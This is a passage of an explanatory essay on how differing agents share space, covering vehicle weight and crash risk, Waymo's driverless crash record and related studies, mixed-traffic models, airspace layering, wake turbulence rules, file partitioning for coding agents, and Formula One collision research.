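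In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used crash records to estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raises the risk of death in a collision by 40 to 50%, holding the weight of one's own vehicle fixed. Momentum and the fourth-power rule predict an increase of about 60% for a 3,500-pound car colliding with a 4,500-pound vehicle instead of a 3,500-pound one. The observed increase is somewhat lower, but real collisions include side impacts and glancing blows, which the formula for a head-on crash does not describe.

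The estimate is for people already in a collision, so it measures severity and not the accident rate. It also describes a harm that buyers of heavy vehicles impose on the people they hit. The extra weight gives each buyer some protection, so buyers who consider only their own safety will choose heavier vehicles than is good for everyone together.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2025 that extra weight substantially lowered drivers' risk of death in vehicles lighter than the US fleet average. Above that average, extra weight gave drivers almost no further protection but still increased the danger to people in other vehicles. Moving from a large pickup to a larger one therefore mostly adds to the risk of others.

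SUVs and pickups have also been mismatched with cars in height. Their stiff front beams used to sit high enough to pass over the structures that absorb energy in a car. Manufacturers have since lowered those beams or added new ones at car height, and the institute found that SUVs had become much less dangerous to people in cars than a decade or so earlier, although many remained far heavier than cars.

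## Driverless cars among human drivers

Driverless taxis are AI agents that already share an environment with people and have a public crash record. Waymo, the dominant US operator, runs passenger cars on city streets. Most of the traffic around them is also passenger cars, so they differ from it more in their driver than in speed or mass.

### Skill and style

Some of the differences between driverless cars and human drivers are in capability. A person usually needs a second or more to notice a hazard and start braking, and longer when drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Software can react faster, and alcohol doesn't affect it. Other differences are in disposition. For example, Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so on a street where most people speed, other drivers will keep passing them.

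Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, compared how people and automated cars follow the vehicle ahead, by fitting one formula to recordings of both:

acceleration = (*V* − *v*)/*τ* + *β*(*u* − *v*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *V* the speed the driver wants at the current gap, and *τ* the time the driver takes to adjust to that desired speed. A driver with a high *β* responds strongly when the vehicle ahead speeds up or slows down. Most human drivers had a *β* above 1, while most automated cars had one below 1. Most people also stopped less than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, while some automated cars left 15 to 20 metres.

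These automated cars used adaptive cruise control, which manages the following distance while a person supervises, so driverless taxis may behave differently. The settings also differed, as the people drove around a single-lane ring and the automated cars drove in ordinary traffic. Two individual cars could differ by more than the two groups' averages did, so "human" and "automated" only roughly describe how a car behaves.

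Fast reactions help a car avoid the vehicle in front, but they do less about the vehicle behind. If two cars travel at speed *v* and the leader brakes to a stop, the follower needs a gap of at least

*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*

where *t* is the follower's reaction time, *b* its braking rate and *a* the leader's. Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (34 mph) and brake at 6 m/s². A person who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a gap of 22.5 metres, and software that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs 7.5. When the software leads and the person follows, the person still needs 22.5 metres, or 27 if the automated car brakes at 8 m/s².

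A driverless car should rarely run into other cars. Human drivers will probably run into it about as often as they run into each other, or more often if it brakes harder than they expect. But it could use its faster reactions to brake earlier and more gently, which would help the driver behind avoid hitting it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault. It takes the human rates from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes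 go unreported.

| Injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| All injury crashes, including other types | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |

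About three of the crashes caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. Differences this large cannot be due to chance. If we treat the human figures as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 94% to 98% for intersection crashes and 36% to 58% for front-to-rear crashes.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo analyzed its own cars, though it used public incident reports and a peer-reviewed method.

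*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts by automated cars to the federal government, whereas people seldom report a scratch to the police. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

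The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its taxis work, while the figure from Teoh and colleagues covers a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's crash rate is lower than both benchmarks, but the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding that the rate is lower.

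Teoh and colleagues also warn that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can outperform that average without being safe. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect of empty cars using federal crash data for all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Counting only driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was also 82% below the human benchmark.

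Another objection is that cheap robotaxis could put more traffic on the road. Their injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, so injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

Driverless cars have still not driven far enough to show whether they are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one over that distance.

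It is also weak evidence about other automated drivers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The software showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. Two automated cars can therefore differ in capability far more than a Waymo and a human driver do.

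### Crashes from behind

In 13 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted (20%), one other vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, compared with 11% of crashes for human-driven cars. Per million miles, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 0.26 times and human-driven cars 0.43 times, a 40% lower rate for Waymo, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymo's higher share of these crashes could reflect braking that other drivers do not expect, or it could result from other kinds of crash being rarer. Waymo cars rear-ended the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

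Waymo's larger data set suggests a smaller improvement. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind, so the two roles are equally common among human drivers. If Waymo cars never ran into other cars, and human drivers ran into them at the usual rate, Waymo's front-to-rear crashes would fall by half. Its front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48%. Allowing for the few times a Waymo runs into another car, human drivers seem to run into Waymos at about 95% of the usual rate. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives about 110%. Both figures are rough because they combine two data sets, but they fit the prediction that a better driver in front does little to prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

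Jang compared the two roles directly, which requires no mileage data and so covers every company. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. The ratio was 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23, compared with 1 for human drivers. The ratio would be low if driverless cars rarely hit anyone, but also if their sudden braking caused others to hit them.

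Judgements about individual crashes are more useful here. Teoh and colleagues looked at all companies' automated cars, including those on supervised test drives, and found 53 front-to-rear crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported. The automated car ran into the vehicle ahead in 3 of them, but the researchers judged that it was, or possibly was, the main contributor in 7. So in at least 4 crashes, they thought the automated car might have been mainly responsible even though another vehicle ran into it. Most of the rest look like ordinary failures by the driver behind.

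The companies write the accounts used to make these judgements, and the wording may affect the result. Jang used a language model to identify, from similar accounts, which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

A mismatch with human expectations may be easier to see in other kinds of crash. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, Jang found that the automated car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. The data don't show whether the automated cars had stopped where people expected them to keep moving or had stopped to avoid a worse collision.

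The pattern was reversed in rear-end crashes, at 52% and 65%, so Jang sees no sign that abrupt braking caused them. This evidence is weak, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a third car, Waymo's comparison does not count the crash, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police crash data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the comparison is consistent, but it would not detect a car that causes a collision without being in it.

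### As the share of automated cars grows

All these figures come from traffic that is almost entirely human. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile that a driverless Waymo drove. A simple model shows what such figures can say about a higher penetration rate. Suppose a share *p* of vehicles is automated and vehicles meet at random. Then

average risk per encounter = (1 − *p*)²*H* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*M* + *p*²*A*

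where *H* is the risk when two human drivers meet, *M* when a human meets an automated car, and *A* when two automated cars meet. The first few automated cars lower the average if *M* is below *H*, and raise it if *M* is above *H*. Risk peaks at some mixture only if *M* is above both *H* and *A*, meaning that people and automated cars each cope better with their own kind than with each other.

Waymo's rate of two-vehicle crashes was 36% of the human rate, and nearly all the other vehicles had human drivers. If Waymo cars have as many encounters per mile as other cars, *M* is about 0.36*H*, so adding the first such cars to human traffic reduces the average risk. The composition effect would also be protective. Even if automated cars never hit each other (*A* = 0), a half-and-half mixture would have a risk of 0.43*H*, below the 0.5*H* halfway between the two uniform populations, probably because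 one careful driver can often prevent a collision.

*A* is almost unknown because automated cars rarely meet. It is not zero, since Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between cars operated by Cruise in 2023. If automated cars crashed more with each other than with human drivers, risk would start rising again as they approached 100% of traffic. If the automated driver were as poor as Autoware, risk would presumably rise from the start.

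Simulations can cover mixes of automated and human-driven cars that do not exist yet. In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fan (2025) simulated a road network with 14 intersections, some with traffic lights and some without. Each automated car was trained by reinforcement learning to keep traffic moving and avoid collisions, and it chose whether to go or stop when it was within 30 metres of an intersection without lights. Elsewhere it followed the same driving formula as the simulated humans. Fan measured the collision rate as the percentage of vehicles that had at least one collision during a 1,000-second run.

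| Automated share of vehicles | 12 intersections without lights, 2 with | 8 without, 6 with | 4 without, 10 with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.48 | 3.14 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.95 | 3.39 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 2.48 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.06 |

Fan tested five such layouts in heavy traffic, then again with a quarter fewer vehicles, and again with left turns replaced by straight movements. In all 15 cases, the collision rate was lower when 80% of vehicles were automated than when 20% were, but in 4 of them it was highest at 40%.

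Those peaks may not be real. Fan reports no margins of error and trained the automated cars from scratch for each setting, so a peak at 40% could simply mean that one round of training went badly. The simulated roads were also very dangerous, with around 1 vehicle in 100 colliding in under 17 minutes. And because Fan did not publish results for 0% or 100%, nobody can calculate a composition effect from the published data.

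The larger difficulty is that Fan's simulated human drivers never become impatient or learn that automated cars tend to stop for them. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the rate at which that gap is closing. Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) used the same formula for human drivers in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which estimated that replacing all of them with automated cars would raise a road's capacity by about 7.5%.

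Both results depend on human behaviour staying fixed, as does the simple model above, which treats *H* and *M* as constants. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness. Popular traffic simulators move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trips, so they fail to reproduce how much drivers vary and adapt. Waymo's record includes real human reactions, but only from people who seldom meet a driverless car.

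### How human drivers adapt

Some evidence suggests that people change how they drive in response to the vehicles around them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, cite a 2014 experiment by Gouy and colleagues in which drivers left shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead when driving beside convoys of trucks that kept short gaps. They also cite work by Reddy and colleagues suggesting that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. If close following became more common as automated cars spread, simulations that assume human driving stays the same would underestimate rear-end crashes.

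Chen and colleagues looked for such adaptation in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each of 63 drivers, aged 18 to 45, took up to four drives of about eight minutes on a simulated motorway. On each drive, a newly generated vehicle had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of being an automated truck, with the four levels in random order.

People spent less time following closely when there were more trucks, which the researchers attribute entirely to people being behind trucks more often. As the truck share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, while the proportion spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%. People kept longer gaps behind trucks in all conditions, and the researchers found no significant change in the gaps they kept behind each type of vehicle.

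The numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion. Drivers kept these short gaps for 28.3% of the time they spent behind cars and 13.2% of the time they spent behind trucks. If neither figure had changed, following more trucks would have lowered the overall share by about 6 percentage points, but it fell by about 10. The remaining 4 points could be due to chance, but drivers may also have adapted somewhat.

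The result may also have more to do with trucks than with automation, because the automated vehicles were 15-metre trucks, larger than the cars. Earlier studies on real roads found that people followed trucks more closely than cars. The longer gaps also did not prevent near-collisions, which Chen and colleagues defined as moments when the driver was within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead. These happened about 3 times per 100 km regardless of the share of trucks, mostly near the ramps, when drivers closed quickly on a slower vehicle.

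Automation can also change how people treat each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis studied this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023). They recruited 300 people online and had them remotely drive robotic vehicles in pairs, in a repeated game where going first was an advantage but somebody had to give way. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering stopped people from developing reciprocity, in which each gives way in turn, even after the researchers switched it off. The option to send messages did not help, because people with automatic steering rarely sent any.

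The researchers suggest that automatic braking supports a person's decision about whether to give way, while automatic steering replaces it. The experiment shows that a device which makes each driver better at avoiding a collision can make a pair of drivers worse at sharing the road, and that this effect can continue after the device is no longer in use. Neither vehicle was driverless, and the experiment does not estimate crashes on real roads.

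### Dedicated lanes

One proposal for reducing conflict between the two kinds of driver is to give automated vehicles their own lane. Chen and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by assigning each driver to one of four motorway layouts. Three layouts reserved a lane for automated vehicles near the ramps. The longest lane began before the stretch where vehicles join and leave the motorway and ended after it. The next longest covered exactly that stretch, and the shortest began and ended within it. The fourth layout had no reserved lane.

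The layouts had no detectable effect on following gaps, near-collisions or travel time. Near-collisions ranged from 1.5 per 100 km with the longest lane to 4.9 with the middle one, compared with 3.2 without a lane. With only 15 to 17 drivers per layout, these differences could be due to chance. The study had 63 drivers, but the researchers had calculated that they needed 116 to detect a medium-sized effect, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

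The risk formula suggests that separating the two types of vehicle may not always be safer. Separation replaces mixed encounters with encounters between vehicles of the same type, which lowers the average risk only if *M* is greater than the average of *H* and *A*. On Waymo's figures, *M* is smaller. If cars like Waymo's had their own lane, for example, human drivers would mostly encounter each other. The calculation assumes that the number of encounters stays the same and uses data from city streets, so it may not hold for trucks on a motorway.

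Automated cars may also separate from human traffic without a reserved lane. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained simulated automated cars to change lanes only to increase their own speed. The two types of vehicle tended to sort themselves into different parts of the road, and both then travelled faster than when fully mixed. Both can gain speed when the space each type needs to maintain its mixed-traffic speed adds up to less than the whole road. If automated cars need half the road and human drivers need 40%, the two groups can divide the remaining 10%. The study did not test whether the separated traffic had fewer crashes.

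## Aircraft and drones sharing airspace

Aviation authorities plan in advance for differences between aircraft, whereas drivers mostly work out for themselves how to share a road with faster or heavier vehicles. For example, authorities assign cruising altitudes by direction of travel and require longer gaps behind heavy aircraft. An aircraft's direction reflects its goal, which is to reach its destination, while its speed, weight and equipment are part of its capability.

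### How often aircraft come into conflict

In air traffic control, two aircraft are in *conflict* if their present courses are predicted to bring them closer than the required separation within a set time. For airliners at cruising altitude, *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) used a separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and looked five minutes ahead. If nobody acts and the aircraft do come too close, this is called an *intrusion*, which is distinct from a collision.

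The expected number of conflicts follows from geometry. Take a flat layer of area *A* in which *N* aircraft cruise at the same altitude, with a required separation *S*. Relative to one aircraft, another moves at some speed *w*. In an hour, the first aircraft therefore sweeps out a strip of length *w* relative to the second, and the strip is 2*S* wide because the other aircraft can pass too close on either side. If the other aircraft is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it lies in the strip is 2*Sw*/*A*. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives

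conflicts per hour = *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × 2*S* × mean relative speed / *A*

The passing rate on roads is the one-dimensional version of this.

If two aircraft both fly at speed *V* and their headings differ by an angle *θ*, their relative speed is 2*V* sin(*θ*/2). When headings are spread evenly over an angle *α*, small differences are more common than large ones, with a probability density of (2/*α*)(1 − *θ*/*α*). Averaging over that density gives

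mean relative speed = (8*V*/*α*)(1 − (2/*α*) sin(*α*/2))

with *α* in radians. If the layer allows all headings, *α* is 2π, the sine is zero, and the result is 4*V*/π, or 1.27*V*. For a 45-degree band, *α* is π/4 and the result is 10.19*V* × (1 − 0.9745), or 0.26*V*.

For example, suppose 100 airliners fly at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour) at the same altitude, inside a circle 300 nautical miles across. They form 4,950 pairs. The formula gives about 357 conflicts an hour if all headings are allowed, and about 73 if headings are limited to a 45-degree band.

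Sunil and colleagues checked the formula by simulating up to 1,600 aircraft at once over a square of 400 by 400 nautical miles. The aircraft cruised on eight levels, and none took avoiding action, so the counts reflect only the design of the airspace.

| Headings allowed on each level | Mean relative speed | Predicted fall in conflicts between cruising aircraft | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
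| 360° | 1.27*V* | – | – |
| 180° | 0.93*V* | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| 90° | 0.51*V* | 60.1% | 63.3% |
| 45° | 0.26*V* | 79.6% | 79.2% |

Fixed cruising levels reduce conflicts even when aircraft can fly any heading at any level. At the highest traffic density, Sunil and colleagues found 35.5% fewer conflicts with eight levels open to all headings than when aircraft could cruise at any altitude. An aircraft on a fixed level can conflict with only the eighth of cruising traffic that shares its level. If aircraft choose altitudes freely in the same 7,700 feet of airspace, each is within 1,000 feet of about a quarter of the others.

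Layers don't help aircraft that are climbing or descending, because they cross other aircraft's levels whatever their heading. Only 18% of the simulated aircraft were climbing or descending at any moment, but with 45-degree bands they were involved in 77.8% of the conflicts. As a result, narrowing the bands from 360 to 45 degrees cut conflicts between cruising aircraft by 79% but total conflicts by only about 46%. Steeper climbs helped in the layered design because aircraft spent less time crossing other levels.

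### The Metropolis simulations

Layers had already done well in Metropolis, an EU-funded project on cities where many people travel by small personal aircraft. Many people expected such dense traffic to need a very strict structure, according to the project's page on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. *The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity* (Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) tested this with more than six million simulated flights over part of an invented city. The area covered 1,600 square nautical miles, with demand for 2,625 to 4,875 aircraft in the air at once. Aircraft had to stay only 250 metres apart horizontally or 150 feet apart vertically.

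Researchers compared four airspace designs. With unrestricted flight, each aircraft flew straight to its destination at its most efficient altitude. Layers also allowed straight routes, but restricted each 300-foot band of altitude to a 45-degree range of headings. Zones worked like a city's roads, with one-way rings around the centre and one-way spokes leading in and out. Tubes were a three-dimensional grid of fixed routes. Each aircraft reserved a time slot at every junction before taking off, and all aircraft in the same layer of tubes had to fly at the same speed.

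The stricter designs, zones and tubes, had significantly more conflicts and intrusions per flight than layers or unrestricted flight. Zones concentrated traffic where the rings met the spokes. In the tubes, wind pushed aircraft off their timetables, and the routes were too tightly packed to absorb the timing errors.

Avoiding action can itself cause conflicts, because an aircraft that turns away from one neighbour may turn towards another. Sunil and colleagues measured this by running the same traffic with and without avoidance software:

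domino effect = (conflicts with avoidance / conflicts without avoidance) − 1

If 100 conflicts become 120, the domino effect is 0.2. At the lowest traffic level, the domino effect was negative for all three designs that used the software. As traffic grew, it became positive for unrestricted flight and zones but stayed negative for layers at every level tested. Aircraft in a layer approach each other slowly and at small angles, so a small correction is usually enough.

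Unrestricted flight used the least energy. Layers used slightly more, since aircraft could still fly straight but not always at their best altitude. Tubes used the most because their routes were much longer. They also carried fewer flights, because when the system could not find a free route, it held the aircraft on the ground for up to 30 minutes, then cancelled the flight if there was still none. Even with fewer flights, the tubes had the most crowded airspace because each flight spent so long in the air.

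The comparison somewhat disadvantaged tubes, because the planning software ignored wind and aircraft in tubes had no software for avoiding each other when the plan failed. Sunil and colleagues also point out that earlier studies got better results with planned routes, generally because they optimised all flights together instead of giving each new flight the shortest free route. Metropolis therefore shows that a timetable without a fallback is fragile, but not that planned routes always fail. The good result for layers also depends on the simulated trips having run in many directions. Sorting aircraft by heading would achieve much less if nearly all of them were going the same way.

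### Different speeds in one layer

The formula for mean relative speed assumes that all aircraft fly equally fast. Two aircraft with speeds *V*₁ and *V*₂, and an angle *θ* between their headings, have a relative speed of √(*V*₁² + *V*₂² − 2*V*₁*V*₂ cos *θ*), which has to be averaged numerically. Sunil, Þórđarson and colleagues calculated this average for airliners flying in all directions at an average of 400 knots in *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (2018). The mean relative speed stayed between 507 and 512 knots whether the speeds were equal, evenly spread, distributed in a bell curve or clustered around two values.

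Speed differences matter more when a layer restricts aircraft to similar headings. In the earlier simulations with a 45-degree band, spreading speeds evenly from 350 to 450 knots raised the mean relative speed from 103.9 to 114.7 knots, and conflicts between cruising aircraft rose by about 11%. Sunil (2019), in *Analyzing and Modeling Capacity for Decentralized Air Traffic Control*, also concludes that the effect of speed grows as the band narrows. With this range of speeds, sorting aircraft by heading cannot reduce the mean relative speed below 33 knots, because that is the average difference in speed between aircraft on exactly the same heading.

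Airliners fly at similar speeds, but one drone can be several times as fast as another. The table gives results from the same formula for hypothetical drones that fly at 20 or 60 knots.

| Drones in the layer | Mean relative speed, all headings (knots) | Mean relative speed, 45° band (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| All slow | 25 | 5 |
| All fast | 76 | 16 |
| Half slow, half fast | 56 | 26 |

When all headings are allowed, a mixed population of fast and slow drones has about 11% more conflicts than the average of the two uniform populations. When headings are limited to a 45-degree band, it has 2.5 times as many conflicts as that average. Mixing speeds has a large effect in the narrow band because a fast drone closes on a slow one at 40 knots or more even when their headings match.

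If an operator has two layers for these drones, giving each type its own layer would reduce conflicts by 60%. Mixing both types in each layer, but limiting each layer to half the range of headings, would reduce conflicts by only about 12%. Separation therefore looks more useful here than dedicated lanes did for driverless cars, though the calculation does not measure how well the drones would resolve their conflicts.

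### Wake turbulence and the order of aircraft

An aircraft's wings leave a wake of two rotating columns of air, strongest behind large jets. The columns sink at 300 to 500 feet a minute and can roll a following aircraft over. *ICAO Wake Turbulence Groups (WTG)*, a set of slides by El Khoury for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), classes a roll of more than 30 degrees as severe. The danger depends on how strong a wake the leading aircraft makes and how well the following one withstands it, so the required gap depends on their order as well as their types.

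ICAO's standard wake turbulence categories are based on maximum take-off mass. According to SKYbrary's *ICAO Wake Turbulence Category* (2025), an aircraft is heavy from 136,000 kg and light up to about 7,000 kg. The Airbus A380 has its own category. The US Federal Aviation Administration's table *Wake Turbulence Take-off Weight Categories and IFR Separation Distances* lists ICAO minimums of 6 nautical miles for a light aircraft behind a heavy one and 4 for a heavy aircraft behind another heavy one. A heavy aircraft behind a light one has no wake minimum, so controllers apply only the ordinary radar separation.

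These distances apply mainly to landing aircraft, while controllers usually space departures by time. Under the FAA's *Consolidated Wake Turbulence (CWT)* (2021), a small aircraft taking off from the same runway must wait two minutes after a heavy one and three after an A380, but a heavy aircraft has no such wait after a small one.

Because the rule depends on order, controllers can reduce the extra spacing that a mix of aircraft needs by changing the landing sequence. Suppose four heavy and four light aircraft are due to land, and the ordinary separation is 3 nautical miles. If the types alternate, starting with a heavy one, the queue is 33 miles long. It is 27 miles if all the heavy aircraft land first, and 24 if all the light ones land first. Eight heavy aircraft would need 28 miles and eight light ones 21, an average of 24.5. Depending on the order, the mixed queue can therefore be 8.5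 miles longer than that average or half a mile shorter.

Weight categories are a crude way to predict the effect of a wake. The FAA's old rules required 4 miles between any two heavy aircraft. That is appropriate when a Boeing 767 follows a much larger 747, but more than necessary when the 747 follows the 767. The FAA now has nine categories, which also account for wingspan and how well an aircraft withstands a wake. It had previously developed a separate distance for each pair of common aircraft types, but adopted categories because they were easier for airports to manage.

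Since November 2020, ICAO has offered seven wake turbulence groups for aircraft as an alternative to its standard categories. *Mitigation of Wake Turbulence Hazard* notes that air traffic authorities must approve their use. The groups shorten many of the required gaps between aircraft but lengthen others. Behind a Boeing 777, an Airbus A320 needs 4 miles instead of 5, while a light aircraft needs 7 instead of 6. A Challenger 300 business jet needs 7 instead of 5, because the standard categories class it as medium, along with the much larger A320.

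### When only some aircraft have the equipment

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their positions from the replies. Those aircraft need a transponder to reply, but they do not need TCAS. Other systems rely on aircraft broadcasting their own positions, so one aircraft needs a transmitter and the other needs a receiver.

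Partial adoption of collision-avoidance equipment gives more protection when one equipped aircraft can prevent a collision than when both aircraft need the equipment. Suppose a share *p* of aircraft has the equipment, and aircraft meet at random. The equipment then protects 1 − (1 − *p*)² of pairs in the first case and *p*² in the second. When half the aircraft are equipped, these figures are 75% and 25%. When 80% are equipped, they are 96% and 64%. In practice, aircraft without the equipment may mostly meet each other, for example at small airfields, which would lower coverage in the first case and raise it in the second.

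In one test, Metropolis added between 4 and 32 "rogue" aircraft that flew haphazardly and ignored the rules, so the other aircraft had to do all the avoiding. More rogues led to more conflicts and intrusions in all four designs, but did not make the intrusions more severe. The tube design was worst affected, because an aircraft in a tube could only speed up or slow down. The avoidance software still significantly reduced intrusions in every design.

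The simulation gave every aircraft perfect knowledge of its neighbours' positions, so even the uncooperative rogues were visible. It did not test what happens when some aircraft are missing from the others' displays, where avoidance software would be unable to react to them.

### What carries over to software agents

An operator can give software agents separate queues, files or time slots, much as aircraft are separated by altitude. The evidence from aviation supports this only by analogy, and most of it concerns predicted conflicts rather than accidents.

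Of the methods used in airspace, reducing the number of pairs that can conflict applies most directly to AI agents. Twelve coding agents in one codebase form 66 pairs, but if they are split into three groups of four, each with its own files, only 18 pairs share files. This works whatever the agents' capabilities, just as fixed flight levels helped even when aircraft at each level could fly in any direction.

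Aircraft sorted into layers by heading rarely conflict because those in the same layer approach each other slowly. Sorting coding agents by goal may not help in the same way, because agents with similar tasks are more likely to edit the same lines. For coding agents, the equivalent of a layer is a set of files rather than a type of task.

The problem of speed differences probably carries over from aircraft to AI agents. If one agent works on a file for two hours while a faster one makes six changes an hour to it, the slow agent's version will be 12 changes out of date when it finishes. Giving the fast agent different files would prevent this, but some work would still affect files they share, such as a library that every group uses. Judging by climbing and descending aircraft, this work could cause most of the remaining conflicts, so an operator should check it most carefully.

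The wake rules suggest that order matters when agents differ in power. Landing light aircraft first shortens the queue, and merging small edits before a large reorganisation would similarly avoid some of the GitHub conflicts in which one pull request changes a file that another has removed. Waiting works for aircraft because a wake fades within minutes. A deleted file stays deleted, so making the second agent wait helps only if it also rereads the files before it starts.

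Fixed time slots look less promising, because agents' tasks often take longer or shorter than planned, as flights did in the Metropolis tubes. A lock, which keeps other agents out of a file until the first has finished, needs no timetable, but it can still make a fast agent wait for a slow one. *Metropolis II*, the successor project, predicts a similar problem in crowded cities and argues that high demand will require aircraft to share airspace instead of reserving blocks of it for some flights.

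## Formula One drivers of similar standing

On roads and in narrow layers of airspace, differences in speed make vehicles meet more often. In motor racing, similarity between drivers may also be dangerous. In *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that two drivers were more likely to collide if their results earlier in the season had been similar.

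The study covers the 45 seasons from 1970 to 2014, with 732 races and 355 drivers. Counting each pair of drivers once for every race that both entered gives 193,395 driver-pair races. In 506 of these, the two drivers had a collision that put at least one of them out of the race. The base rate is therefore 0.26% per driver-pair race, or roughly 0.7 collisions per race.

The count leaves out crashes involving three or more cars, as well as contacts after which both drivers finished the race. It does not grade collisions by severity, so the study measures only the accident rate.

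### Structural equivalence

Two drivers are *structurally equivalent* if they have beaten the same opponents and lost to the same opponents. To measure this, Piezunka and colleagues built a table with a row and a column for every driver. The entry in row J and column K is the number of races so far that season in which J finished ahead of K. A driver's row therefore lists wins over each opponent, and the same driver's column lists losses to each.

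Suppose four drivers have raced four times. Ada won every race, Dee always came last, and Ben and Cal each came second twice and third twice.

| Races finished ahead of | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Ben's and Cal's rows differ by 2 in two places, so they are √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 apart. Their columns are also 2.83 apart, which makes a total distance *d* of 5.66. For Ada and Dee, the most different pair, *d* is 13.86. The formula is

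structural equivalence = 1 − *d* / (largest *d* of any pair)

Ben and Cal score 1 − 5.66/13.86 = 0.59, Ada and Dee score 0, and the other four pairs score 0.35.

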